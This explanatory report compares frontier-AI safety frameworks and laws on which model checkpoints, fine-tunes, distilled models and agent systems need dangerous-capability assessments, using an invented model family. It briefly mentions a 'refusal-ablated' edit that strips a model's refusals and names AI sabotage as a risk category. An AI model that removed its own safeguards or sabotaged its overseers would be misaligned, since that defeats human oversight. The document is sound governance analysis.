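# Which AI model versions and derivatives must be assessed for dangerous capabilities: company frameworks, the EU AI Act and California's SB 53

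## Checkpoints, fine-tuned versions, derivatives and systems

Companies that develop the most capable AI models test them for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. A model with such an ability needs stronger safeguards before release, and in some cases before further development. Developers wrote the first rules for this testing themselves, as voluntary policies. The earliest dates from September 2023, and twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI. Legislators followed with the European Union's AI Act of 2024 and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) of 2025.

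These rules mostly apply to "models", but it is hard to say what counts as one model. A single training effort produces many saved copies, called checkpoints. The developer keeps training the model after release, outsiders fine-tune their own copies, and other firms build products around it. Some of these versions and products may be more dangerous than the version the developer tested. Who must test them, if anyone, depends on definitions that differ between the rules.

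### An invented model family

Suppose a fictional company called Osier builds a language model called Larch. The model consists of an architecture, which is a fixed plan of calculations, and a trillion adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Osier's first and largest training run processes 33 trillion tokens, which are words and pieces of words, and keeps adjusting the weights so that the model predicts the next token a little better. The engineers save a copy of the weights at regular intervals, and each copy, called a checkpoint, is a working model.

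The last checkpoint of this run can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, so Osier moves on to post-training, which is all training after the first large run. Its engineers fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, more selective set of examples, in this case sample conversations. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts coding and research tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This stage yields dozens more checkpoints. Osier releases one of them as Larch 1.0 and publishes its weights, so anyone can download and alter them.

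Three months later Osier releases Larch 1.1, after a short extra round of reinforcement learning on programming. Larch 1.2 follows after a much longer round. Both are versions, meaning updates that the original developer treats as part of an existing model. Google DeepMind's voluntary *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) counts checkpoints and versions as the same model if their base capabilities "stem primarily from the same foundational training run". All three Larch releases would be one model on that reading. Versions that share a name can still behave differently, however. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) lists three dated versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o and warns against assuming that a new version behaves like the last, since even adding similar training data can change performance abruptly.

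Pell, a small outside security firm, downloads Larch 1.0 and fine-tunes it on a billion tokens of articles about software flaws. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that needs little computing power because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on to them. The result is a derivative, a term that covers any model made from another, whoever makes it. People make many such changes to real open models. *CertClaim* (2026), a study of how to verify which model a coding service runs, lists the open model Qwen3.5-27B in an official compressed form and in several altered ones, including a fine-tune for agent work and a "refusal-ablated" edit, which removes the model's tendency to refuse requests.

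Osier makes Larch Mini, a model with 50 billion parameters, by distillation, which means training it to reproduce the outputs of Larch 1.2. Mini shares no weights with its teacher but picks up part of the teacher's ability. A distilled model can also descend from two models. The model registry of *Witness Overlap* (2026) includes DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which is named after both its teacher, DeepSeek's R1, and the source of its starting weights, a model from Alibaba's Qwen family. The registry also lists at least eight models that outside groups trained from this model.

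The last member of the family comes from a firm called Wick, which rents access to Larch 1.2 and does no training. Wick writes standing instructions for the model (a system prompt), gives it a web browser and a place to run code, stores its notes between steps, and adds a program that calls the model repeatedly until a task is done. This agent is a system, meaning a model together with the tools, instructions and software through which people use it. Users may not be able to tell from a product's name which model is answering. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, where a request that set off a safeguard could go to a different model, Opus 4.8.

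### Why laws count FLOP

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of them that go into making a model. A common rule of thumb puts it at six operations per parameter per token, which for Larch's first run gives

6 × 10^12 parameters × 3.3 × 10^13 tokens ≈ 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

Training compute appeals to legislators for practical reasons. A developer can calculate it from its plans before training starts, a regulator can check it against the number of chips and the hours they ran, and nobody has to agree first on how to test for danger. Larger training runs have also tended to produce more capable models. The EU AI Act therefore presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP belongs in its top class, models "with systemic risk", and SB 53 reserves the term "frontier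 model" for those trained with more than 10^26. Companies need not use these thresholds in their own policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's duties under the two laws, explains that its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) does not depend on legal compute thresholds.

For the Larch family the figures run as follows.

| Object | Maker | Compute added (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
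| First training run | Osier | 2 × 10^26 |
| Post-training, up to Larch 1.0 | Osier | 4 × 10^25 |
| Larch 1.1 | Osier | 5 × 10^24 |
| Larch 1.2, on top of 1.1 | Osier | 3 × 10^25 |
| Fine-tune of Larch 1.0 | Pell | at most 6 × 10^21 |
| Larch Mini | Osier | 6 × 10^24 |
| Agent product | Wick | 0 |

Pell's whole project takes about one forty-thousandth of the compute that went into Larch 1.0. Larch Mini is harder to classify. Its own training, on 20 trillion tokens, stays below the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. But Osier also had to run Larch 1.2 over those tokens to produce the outputs that Mini imitates, which took another 4 × 10^25 operations, at roughly two per parameter per token. Whether Mini exceeds the threshold therefore depends on whether the compute used to produce those outputs counts.

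### Thresholds and assessments

People worry about what a model can do, and compute is only a proxy for that. A dangerous capability threshold is a level of ability at which a framework or law calls for extra safeguards or scrutiny. Nine of the twelve company policies that METR compared contain such thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one for AI systems that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. The threshold in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* depends on whether a model would substantially contribute to a listed threat scenario. These thresholds describe what somebody could do with a model, so a test score alone rarely shows whether a model has reached one.

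Settling it takes an assessment, which combines evaluations (structured tests of ability) with a judgement about what their results mean. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by an industry body, describes how its members do this. If Osier wanted to assess Larch 1.0 for biological weapons, it would begin with threat modelling, working out with specialists how an attack might unfold. The simplest test is then to compare Larch with an older model that Osier has already judged safe. If Larch does consistently worse on biology questions, Osier can stop there. Otherwise, it can look for bottlenecks. Specialists may think, for example, that a lack of laboratory skill stops most novices, so Osier would test whether Larch can coach a novice through laboratory procedures. The most demanding option is to simulate the threat by having novices attempt a harmless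 version of the key steps, some with the model and some without. The difference in their success rates measures how much the model helps.

The natural way to assess an update or derivative is to compare it with an earlier model, called the baseline. Osier could compare Larch 1.2 with either 1.1 or 1.0. If it compares each version only with the one before, two small changes may each look harmless even when their combined effect would not.

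A result also depends on how hard the testers tried. OpenAI treats a one-time test as a lower bound on a model's ability, because better tools and techniques may later bring out more. Google DeepMind tries to allow for this by adding software and computing time during tests, to approximate the systems people will probably build with the model.

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It based this on several days of evaluations and the advice of experts. By 1 September it had gathered more evidence and concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the Critical threshold, the higher of the two in its *Preparedness Framework*. This finding assumes that someone gives Astra suitable tools and access. OpenAI found that, with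 them, the model can find previously unknown software vulnerabilities and turn them into working attacks on a wide range of well-defended targets, without a human directing each step.

### Three questions for every definition

Any law or company framework that requires assessments must determine, explicitly or implicitly, which model versions, derivatives and systems it covers, which changes call for a new assessment, and who must carry it out.

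Any of the three models could go unassessed. Larch Mini might not be covered at all if a law counts only the compute used in its own training. Few would doubt that rules for Larch extend to Larch 1.1, but each text also has a trigger, the condition that makes a new assessment due. A short round of training on programming might raise the model's hacking ability past a threshold without meeting that condition. For Pell's fine-tune, the problem is more likely to be who is responsible for assessing it. Osier did not make it and may not know that it exists, while Pell may be too small, or may have used too little compute, for any duty to apply.

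### Where the model ends and the system begins

Wick altered no weights for its agent, so it is unclear whether it changed a model at all. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) tried to draw the boundary between models and systems. They screened 896 academic papers, reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found many definitions of "AI system" but few of "AI model". The definitions of "AI model" were often circular in effect because they described a model only by its place in a system. Most official definitions derive from documents of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation that changed what it meant by "model" between 2019 and 2024.

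Sun and colleagues propose that, for today's neural networks, a model consists of its trained parameters and their architecture. A system consists of one or more models, an interface that takes in inputs and delivers outputs, and any configuration and extra components that connect them. A part belongs to the model if it is a component of the system and is made of trained parameters. Weights meet both conditions, and so does a LoRA add-on, which means that Pell has a changed model. The model does not include system prompts, settings for the randomness of outputs, or databases that it consults while running. Agents with memory and tools are systems, so on this view Wick sells a system with an unmodified Larch 1.2 inside it. The proposal is less consistent on safety filters. Sun and colleagues first allow that a filter with trained parameters may be part of the model, but later treat output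 filters in general as part of the system.

The boundary between a model and a system matters because the EU AI Act gives separate duties to providers of general-purpose models and providers of high-risk systems. A firm that changes a model may become the provider of a new one, while a firm that builds around an unchanged model can at most acquire duties for the system. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) reports that, after a 2026 amendment, the duties for high-risk systems apply from December 2027 at the earliest. A Shanghai court faced the same issue in September 2025, when it convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app that ran on another company's language model, of producing obscene materials for profit. The developers argued that the ability to write such material was inherent in the model, but the court looked at what they had added, including altered system prompts, and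 held them responsible.

The division between models and systems works less well for dangerous capabilities than it did for AlienChat. The definition is clear enough to apply, but what a model can do may depend on the system around it. OpenAI's finding about Astra depends on the use of tools, which are part of the system. An agent like Wick's could be the first member of the Larch family to cross a threshold even though Osier's model inside it is unchanged, and a rule triggered only by changes to models would not apply. How much this matters would depend largely on whether Osier had tested Larch 1.2 with similar tools.

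Sun and colleagues also leave open when a modified model becomes a new one. They cite the European Commission's guideline that a modification may create a new model if it uses a third of the original training compute. They doubt that compute is the right measure, because a little fine-tuning can remove safety behaviour while far more extensive training may change less. A third of the compute used to train Larch 1.0 would be 8 × 10^25 FLOP, more than 13,000 times what Pell used.

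### The texts compared

Voluntary and binding rules overlap. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a company's own wording can have legal force. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI binds only the companies that sign it, but they can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act.

The companies' policies also change quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, an article for the news site The Next Web, Constantin (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* in August.

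| Text | Version or date | Legal force | Unit it regulates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Voluntary | Publicly deployed models and the riskiest internal ones |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | 3.1, 17 April 2026 | Voluntary | Frontier models, including their checkpoints and versions |
| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework | 2 | Voluntary | Models, judged against threat scenarios |
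| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | 2, 15 April 2025 | Voluntary | "Covered systems" |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | May 2026 | Company text written to meet SB 53 and the EU Code | Models that SB 53 and the EU AI Act cover |
| EU AI Act | 2024; duties for general-purpose models since August 2025 | Binding | General-purpose models and, separately, AI systems |
| European Commission guidelines | July 2025 | Official interpretation | General-purpose models, including modified ones |
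| EU Code of Practice | July 2025 | Voluntary; a way to show compliance | General-purpose models with systemic risk |
| SB 53 | Signed September 2025, in force January 2026 | Binding | Frontier models and their developers |

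## How much change triggers a new assessment under company frameworks

The first company policies set a factor by which training compute could grow, and a number of months that could pass, before the next assessment was due. Companies have since dropped the compute factors. The current policies mostly require a new assessment when a change is "material" or "significant", and the company that made the model decides whether it is.

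### Fourfold, sixfold and the calendar

In version 1.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic (2023) promised to evaluate its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for improvements in training methods. If Osier uses twice as many operations to train a new model and also finds a method that gets twice as much out of each one, effective compute rises fourfold. Anthropic also promised an evaluation every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools.

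Anthropic paired the fourfold interval with a sixfold safety buffer. It wanted its tests to give a warning some way before a model became dangerous, so that it would not have to stop training during every round of tests. If D is the effective compute at which the danger begins, a sixfold buffer means the tests give a warning from D/6 upwards. In the worst case, a model passes a test just below D/6 and is next tested at four times that compute, just below two thirds of D. The second test gives the warning while the model is still about a third below D.

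Google DeepMind adopted a looser form of the same idea in May 2024. Under version 1.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company aims, but does not promise, to evaluate models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and for every three months of fine-tuning progress. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the buffer was also to be at least sixfold. If the buffer is exactly sixfold, a model that passes a test just below D/6 may not be tested again until just below D, which leaves almost no margin.

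Both companies added a time-based trigger because compute alone is a poor guide to how much an update changes a model. Larch 1.0 took 2.4 × 10^26 operations to train, and Larch 1.2 took a total of 2.75 × 10^26, or 1.15 times as many. If its methods stayed the same, Osier would have to add another 7.2 × 10^26 operations to Larch 1.0 before a fourfold rule took effect. Larch 1.2 might be far better at breaking into networks and still fall far short of that threshold. The three-month rule would have triggered assessments of both Larch 1.2 and Larch 1.1, which came out three months after Larch 1.0.

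### How to measure effective compute

Anthropic gave a fuller definition in version 2.2 of its policy, dated 14 May 2025. Suppose a new pretrained model does better on some relevant tasks than the baseline model. The developer works out how much more compute the baseline would have needed to do equally well. If the answer is K times as much, effective compute has risen by a factor of K. In symbols, let P(C) be the performance that the old method reaches with compute C. If the baseline used C₀ and the new model scores s, then

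K = C\* / C₀, where P(C\*) = s.

Osier could find C\* by training a series of smaller models with the old method, plotting their performance against compute, and extending the curve until it reaches the new model's score.

The result depends on which tasks go into the score. Anthropic planned to use a weighted combination of datasets from areas such as coding and science, which can hide a large improvement in one area. Suppose Osier weights coding and science equally and averages the two factors on a logarithmic scale. If a new model's coding has improved as if by six times the compute and its science has not improved, its combined factor is √6, or about 2.4. That is under the limit of four, although coding alone exceeds it. Anthropic called the measurement an open research question and said it might switch to another metric.

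This definition applies to pretrained models, so it leaves out the reinforcement learning that produced Larch 1.1 and 1.2. For gains of that kind, version 2.2 required a comprehensive assessment once six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated, regardless of how large they were. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no metric for the improvements themselves.

A model counted as "notably more capable" than the last one to go through a comprehensive assessment if it met either condition, fourfold effective compute or six months. A model that met neither needed no further testing. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could order a comprehensive assessment at other times, but the policy did not give the officer the power to skip one.

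### Why the numbers went

Anthropic lengthened the interval from three months to six in October 2024. According to the policy's changelog, the shorter interval had led teams to run evaluations often instead of making them more thorough and improving their methods. The policy's web page, last updated in May (Anthropic, 2026), still includes a review of the first year. According to that review, Anthropic had finished its most recent round of evaluations three days late, and its staff had used the extra time to get better performance out of the models. In one domain, it had not explicitly designed its evaluations to establish the sixfold buffer. Its techniques could not predict a buffer with confidence, so it relied on observation and rough estimates. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

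Anthropic removed the buffer in the same revision, explaining that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to say precisely how large a buffer should be. That uncertainty also weakened the case for the fourfold interval, because the worst-case calculation above works only if the buffer is larger than the interval. A developer that does not know the size of its buffer cannot tell whether testing at every fourfold increase is frequent enough.

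Anthropic dropped the fourfold rule in version 3.0, a complete rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026. Its general reason for the rewrite is that if one developer pauses for safety while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. That explains why the company no longer promises to hold back regardless of its competitors, but not why it stopped using a multiple to schedule its tests. Anthropic gives no separate reason for that change in the changelog. The closest it comes is a remark that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold.

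The rewrite also changed the consequences of an assessment. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, the company had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of danger. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from the day of the release, predicted that the move away from "hard commitments" would upset some people, but pointed out that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy.

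Google DeepMind has also dropped its sixfold interval. The version history in its current framework lists only dates for the three earlier versions and gives no reason for the change. OpenAI says advances in reasoning can bring out new capabilities with less training than before, so it can release better models more often. That would make any compute multiple less useful. If a short round of reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable, a developer that waits for compute to quadruple will reassess the model too late.

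### Two conditions at Google DeepMind

Under version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated 17 April 2026, a new frontier model must undergo a full assessment against the framework's thresholds, which the company calls a critical capability assessment, before its first external release (with a possible exception for small, low-risk models). A later version whose base capabilities still come mainly from the same initial training run needs another full assessment only if it has either meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance, and the company also believes that this increase could materially undermine its case for considering the model's risks acceptable.

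If Osier followed the same rules, it would wait until the round of post-training ended and then compare the new Larch 1.1 checkpoints with Larch 1.0, the last checkpoint to go through a full assessment. It would look at where the new version came from, its size, the kinds of input and output it handles, and its scores on general benchmarks. Programming scores have risen a good deal, so Osier would then review its reasons for accepting the risks of Larch 1.0. If it accepted them because Larch 1.0 fell well short of the threshold for cyberattack, it could run a light version of its hacking tests on Larch 1.1. If the result was still well below the threshold, that reason would still hold, and Osier could release Larch 1.1 without a full assessment.

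The outcome could differ if Larch 1.0 had already reached the threshold and Osier had released it with safeguards. Osier would then have to consider whether the same safeguards would be adequate for a stronger model. Google DeepMind also considers what other publicly available models can do, because it reasons that one more model adds little risk if similar ones are already available with few protections. By that reasoning, a large gain that only brought Larch level with a competitor might not call for a full assessment.

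This rule is weak because a developer must already know something about a version's dangerous capabilities to decide whether to assess them. The light tests are meant to provide that knowledge, but the framework makes them optional (the company "may" run them). General benchmarks are a poor substitute because a version can improve sharply at one dangerous task while its overall scores barely change.

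The framework replaces the old sixfold buffer with alert thresholds, which Google DeepMind sets slightly below its critical capability levels. They should warn the company that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, the company may test more often or move the thresholds. The purpose is the same as in 2024, but the framework no longer states how much growth the buffer allows for.

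Much also depends on whether Osier has made a new model or another version. By Larch 1.2, post-training has used 7.5 × 10^25 operations, more than a third of what the first run took. If post-training eventually used more compute than the first run, people could reasonably disagree about which of the two mainly produced the model's base capabilities. The framework has no measure for this. Larch Mini has its own training run, so it looks like a new model, but the automatic assessment is for frontier models, whose general capabilities come near or exceed those of the company's other models. Google DeepMind says it may check whether a model below the frontier needs a full assessment.

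### Regular reports at Anthropic

Anthropic still reviews its models on a schedule. Under version 3.4 of its framework, in force since 8 July 2026, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all models in public deployment on a chosen coverage date, along with some internal ones, and includes evidence about each model's capabilities. A model with a small update is therefore examined even if nobody thinks it has changed much, although Anthropic expects to analyse similar models as a group. None of the other three companies has a comparable schedule.

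Anthropic must do an extra analysis between reports when it publicly deploys a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. This comparison covers chemical and biological weapons, high-stakes misalignment (such as an AI system carrying out sabotage) and automated research, but not cyberattack. The policy does not specify how large a difference must be to count as significant.

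A report's coverage date can fall up to 30 days before its publication, which lengthens the maximum time between a model's release and the first report that covers it. Suppose Osier adopts these rules, chooses 1 January as its coverage date and publishes on 31 January. The next report is due by 31 July. If Osier releases Larch 1.2 on 2 January and does not judge it significantly more capable, almost seven months can pass before a Risk Report covers it. If Osier withdraws Larch 1.2 before the next coverage date, neither report has to include it.

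These rules determine when Anthropic must publish an analysis, but the company may well test a model earlier. It also publishes system cards, which describe a model's behaviour and test results, when it releases new models. Someone who reads only the Risk Reports would therefore underestimate how often Anthropic tests its models. Unlike version 2.2, however, the current policy doesn't state how much improvement makes a comprehensive assessment compulsory.

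### New tools and new compute at Meta

Version 2 of Meta's framework, dated 7 April 2026, requires a published assessment, called a preparedness report, for each wide release of what Meta calls Frontier AI. A model can qualify as Frontier AI through its capability in one of the framework's risk areas, or through training that uses at least 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A qualifying model needs a report if it was trained from scratch. A significant update to a released model also needs one if it involves a substantial increase in computing resources, or if the model has crossed one of Meta's risk thresholds.

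For the compute condition, Meta compares the cumulative compute behind the update with that behind the last version that had a published report. If Osier published a report on Larch 1.0 and none on Larch 1.1, it would have to compare the 2.75 × 10^26 operations behind Larch 1.2 with the 2.4 × 10^26 behind Larch 1.0. It is unclear whether this increase of about 15% would count as substantial, because Meta gives no figure.

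Meta's framework goes further than Google DeepMind's on tools. Meta requires a new report when significant changes to a released model, such as new tools, scaffolding (software that organises a model's work into steps), or new kinds of input or output, materially increase its capabilities in the risk areas. If Osier itself had built an agent like Wick's around Larch 1.2, this rule could apply even though the weights had not changed. Meta also promises to update an existing report after a major incident or when it gives people more access to a model, for example by publishing the weights of a previously closed one.

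Smaller changes need no new report. If a modification increases a model's dangerous capabilities but is not "material", Meta presumes that the modified model keeps the old risk rating, and its safeguards must be at least as strong as before. This sensibly avoids repeating the whole assessment after every minor adjustment, but the rule has no provision for successive non-material changes, so each modified model could inherit its rating from one that had itself inherited it.

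Part of the framework does use numbers, though they apply after testing has begun. In cybersecurity, Meta starts with simple hacking challenges and gives the model ten attempts at each. If the model scores below 75% in every category, it stays in the lowest risk class and Meta need not run harder tests. The score is the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts, so for a single challenge the corresponding chance of success per attempt, p, follows from

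1 − (1 − p)^10 = 0.75, which gives p ≈ 0.13.

A model that solves a challenge about once in eight tries qualifies for the next round. This is a cautious threshold, and outsiders could check a published result against it.

### Distance from the threshold at OpenAI

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, covers any new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" if no existing Safeguards Report deals with the corresponding risks. A Safeguards Report describes the protections for a deployment and the evidence that they work. The framework also covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release externally and any agentic system that substantially extends what OpenAI's models can do.

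OpenAI runs automated evaluations on each model the framework covers and sends the results to its Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders. The group can recommend safeguards, call for deeper tests, or conclude that the model has not crossed a threshold. When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the group makes the final decision.

OpenAI gives two further examples for later changes. One is a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as letting them fine-tune it or releasing its weights, if the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply as a result. The other is "incremental updates or distilled models with unexpectedly significant increases in capability". In a footnote, OpenAI adds that models it distils, fine-tunes or quantizes (compresses by storing the weights less precisely) from a model below the High threshold "will ordinarily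 not require additional safety measures", unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly.

Osier trains Larch 1.2 at length on programming and expects it to become much better, so the word "unexpectedly", read literally, excludes this improvement from the example. That may not matter, because the general rule would still cover Larch 1.2 if it had a plausible chance of reaching a threshold. A more practical problem is how the company would learn of an unexpected increase. Google DeepMind has a specific check for new versions after post-training, while OpenAI does not say which test a distilled model or small update must pass before the company can treat it as not covered.

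The footnote would exempt Larch Mini only if Osier had found its teacher, Larch 1.2, to be below the High threshold. If Larch 1.2 were above it, Osier could still argue that the Safeguards Report for Larch 1.2 covered the same risks, provided that Mini had the same protections and no plausible chance of reaching a higher threshold.

The rewrite that Constantin reported in August 2026 may treat updates differently.

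### Four updates of 20%

Any rule based on improvement needs a baseline, and the choice of baseline can matter more than the size of improvement the rule allows. Suppose Osier made four small updates to Larch 1.0, called A to D, that each raised effective compute by 20%, and its policy called for a full assessment after an increase of 50%.

| Version | Compared with the previous version | Compared with Larch 1.0, the last assessed |
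|---|---|---|
| Update A | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Update B | 1.20 | 1.44 |
| Update C | 1.20 | 1.73 |
| Update D | 1.20 | 2.07 |

If Osier compares each update with the one before, it never has to assess the model again, no matter how many updates of this size it makes. By update D, the model has slightly more than twice the effective compute of the version that Osier assessed. If Osier instead compares each update with Larch 1.0, it must carry out an assessment at update C.

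The better baseline still needs a buffer. Suppose a dangerous ability appears at exactly twice the effective compute of Larch 1.0, and update C falls short of that. Once Osier has assessed C, C becomes the new baseline. Update D has the dangerous ability but needs no assessment, because it has only 20% more effective compute than C. Osier avoids this only if its tests of C show that the ability is close. With a 50% buffer, the tests would show this from 1.33 times the effective compute of Larch 1.0, and C is well past that.

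On the same figures, the old multiples would have triggered a new assessment late, because effective compute passes four times the baseline only at the eighth update and six times at the tenth. If Osier released an update every month, the time limits would have required an assessment much sooner. The first policies would have required one after three months, when the model had reached 1.73 times the baseline, and Anthropic's later rule after six months, when it had reached just under three times.

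Google DeepMind uses the safer baseline, the last checkpoint that went through a full assessment. However, the glossary in version 3.1 of its framework illustrates a material increase with a model that reaches a critical level "the previous version" had not reached. The main text is clear, so this is probably loose drafting, but someone who relied on the glossary could use the weaker comparison. Meta avoids this problem for compute by counting from the last version with a published report, but it names no baseline for increases in capability.

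Anthropic compares a new model with all those whose risks it has publicly analysed, and a system card can count as such an analysis. If Osier followed this rule and published a risk analysis with each of the four updates, it would only need to compare update D with update C, and no extra analysis would be required. This matters less because each update would already have received some analysis, and the next Risk Report would cover whichever versions were still in use. The rule also lets a weaker model improve a great deal without triggering a new analysis. Larch Mini could become three times as capable and still be less capable than Larch 1.2. This is reasonable if both models have the same safeguards, but much less so if Osier keeps Larch 1.2 on its own servers and lets anyone download Mini.

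OpenAI's general rule largely avoids the difficulty because it depends on how near a model is to a threshold, so it makes no difference whether Osier got there in one step or four. But someone has to notice that the fourth small update has brought Osier near the threshold, and a developer that regards each update as routine may not check.

### Fixed rules and judgement

The strongest argument for using numbers is that a company can be caught breaking them. Because its policy specified three months, Anthropic could report that it was three days late. If a rule instead covers models that are "significantly more capable", a company can set a very high bar for "significantly" without breaking an explicit promise.

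However, only the time-based trigger was easy to check. To verify a fourfold increase in effective compute, an outsider would need the developer's test data and the curve relating performance to compute, and Anthropic had not settled on a method for the calculation. The fourfold trigger also didn't account for how close a model was to a dangerous capability. A model far below every threshold can grow fourfold without becoming a threat, while one just below a threshold may cross it after a slight improvement. Version 2.2 partly addressed this by letting the Responsible Scaling Officer limit further training to less than a fourfold increase when a model was just below a threshold.

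A company that relies on judgement can take account of such differences, and of new tools or a change in who has access to the weights. If it has to explain its reasoning, it may also examine a small but worrying change that a formula would miss. But the people making the judgement work for the company that wants to release the model. Google DeepMind makes a second full assessment depend partly on what it believes, and does not promise in its section on disclosure to publish its reasoning when it decides that none is necessary. Meta leaves deployment decisions to its Chief AI Officer or its Director of Alignment and Risk.

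Anthropic commissions a third party about once a year to check whether it has followed its main procedures. The reviewer could easily establish whether a Risk Report appeared within six months, but the review is not meant to address substantive questions, such as whether the company was right to call a new model only slightly more capable. Anthropic must obtain a full external review of a Risk Report only if the report covers models past its threshold for automated AI research and has significant redactions, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of its governing bodies, requests a review.

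A fixed minimum that companies could exceed but not reduce would keep most of the advantages of both approaches. Anthropic had roughly this arrangement in version 2.2 of its framework, and its current schedule keeps part of it. Companies could also publish each new version's results beside those of the last fully assessed version. Outsiders might still not know whether a doubling was dangerous, but they would see it build up over four updates.

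The table lists the current rules alongside the earlier ones. Its last column shows whether adding tools to a model without changing its weights can require the developer to produce a new assessment or report.

| Policy | What makes an assessment or analysis due | Baseline | Do new tools alone count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0, September 2023 | Fourfold effective compute; also every three months | Previous evaluation | Through the three-month check |
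| Google DeepMind 1.0, May 2024 | As an aim: sixfold effective compute; three months of fine-tuning progress | Previous evaluation | Not named |
| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | Fourfold effective compute, or six months of fine-tuning and similar gains | Last comprehensively assessed model | Through the six-month clock |
| OpenAI 2, April 2025 | Plausible chance of reaching a threshold whose risks no Safeguards Report addresses | None needed for the general rule; unstated for updates | Yes, if significant |
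| Google DeepMind 3.1, April 2026 | New frontier model; or a version with a material gain that could undermine the case for accepting its risks | Last fully assessed checkpoint | Not named |
| Meta 2, April 2026 | Model trained from scratch; substantially more compute; a crossed risk threshold; a material gain in a risk area | For compute, the last version with a published report | Yes, if the gain is material |
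| Anthropic 3.4, July 2026 | Risk Report every three to six months; extra analysis for a "significantly more capable" model | For the extra analysis, all publicly analysed models | Not named |

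## Which copy is tested, and when

When a change is large enough to call for a new assessment, the developer must still choose which checkpoint to test and when. Most company rules tie the deadline to the release date. By then the model has usually existed inside the company for weeks or months, and the released checkpoint may not be the one the testers examined.

### Why the tested checkpoint may not be the released one

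Testing takes time, and training often continues during it. Suppose Osier's tests for hacking and biological weapons take three weeks. Osier starts them on 1 March with the newest checkpoint of Larch 1.2, while its engineers continue reinforcement learning. By 22 March it has results for that checkpoint, but a better one is ready for release. Osier can delay the release and repeat the tests, or argue that the two checkpoints are similar enough for the old results to apply to the new one.

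Developers also deliberately test a different copy from the one most customers get. A finished model has learned to refuse dangerous requests, and testers learn little from a refusal about whether the model could have done the task. Meta therefore typically assesses and assigns a risk level to a version from before it applied safety measures, then separately analyses how much risk remains with the measures in place. OpenAI likewise published hacking results for Astra with Daybreak Blue access, which is meant for defensive security work, rather than for Astra in the default product. Testing the more dangerous copy is the safer way to err, because someone who steals the weights or finds a way round the refusals may get the unprotected version.

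Testing an early checkpoint doesn't provide this margin. Anthropic tested six checkpoints of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model it released in February 2025, and found that some did better on weapons tasks and others on hacking or autonomous work. A company that tests only one checkpoint can't assume it is the most dangerous in every area.

Two copies with the same name can differ a great deal. OpenAI previewed its reasoning model o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. On ARC-AGI-1, a test made up of visual puzzles, the preview scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing time. The released model scored 41% on the low setting and 53% on medium. OpenAI confirmed to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, that the released model was different from the preview and had been tuned for chat and product use. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, OpenAI had reported more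 than 25% for the preview, while the research organisation Epoch AI measured about 10% for the released model.

These gaps arose because the released o3 had different weights and less computing time per puzzle, and because Epoch AI used a newer set of problems. Neither test measures a dangerous capability. The released copy was weaker than the preview, so anyone who relied on the preview's results would have overestimated it. If Osier tests a checkpoint on 1 March and then spends three weeks training it to program, the test is likely to underestimate the resulting model.

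Outsiders can rarely work out such differences from the published documents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the values the company published for earlier models reflect the versions it tested at launch, while the values it now gives for comparison may come from later versions. Two system cards can therefore give different scores for a model of the same name, and a reader may not know whether the model or the test changed. Mistakes can also change the scores. Nineteen days after publication, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, because it had set up the evaluation wrongly.

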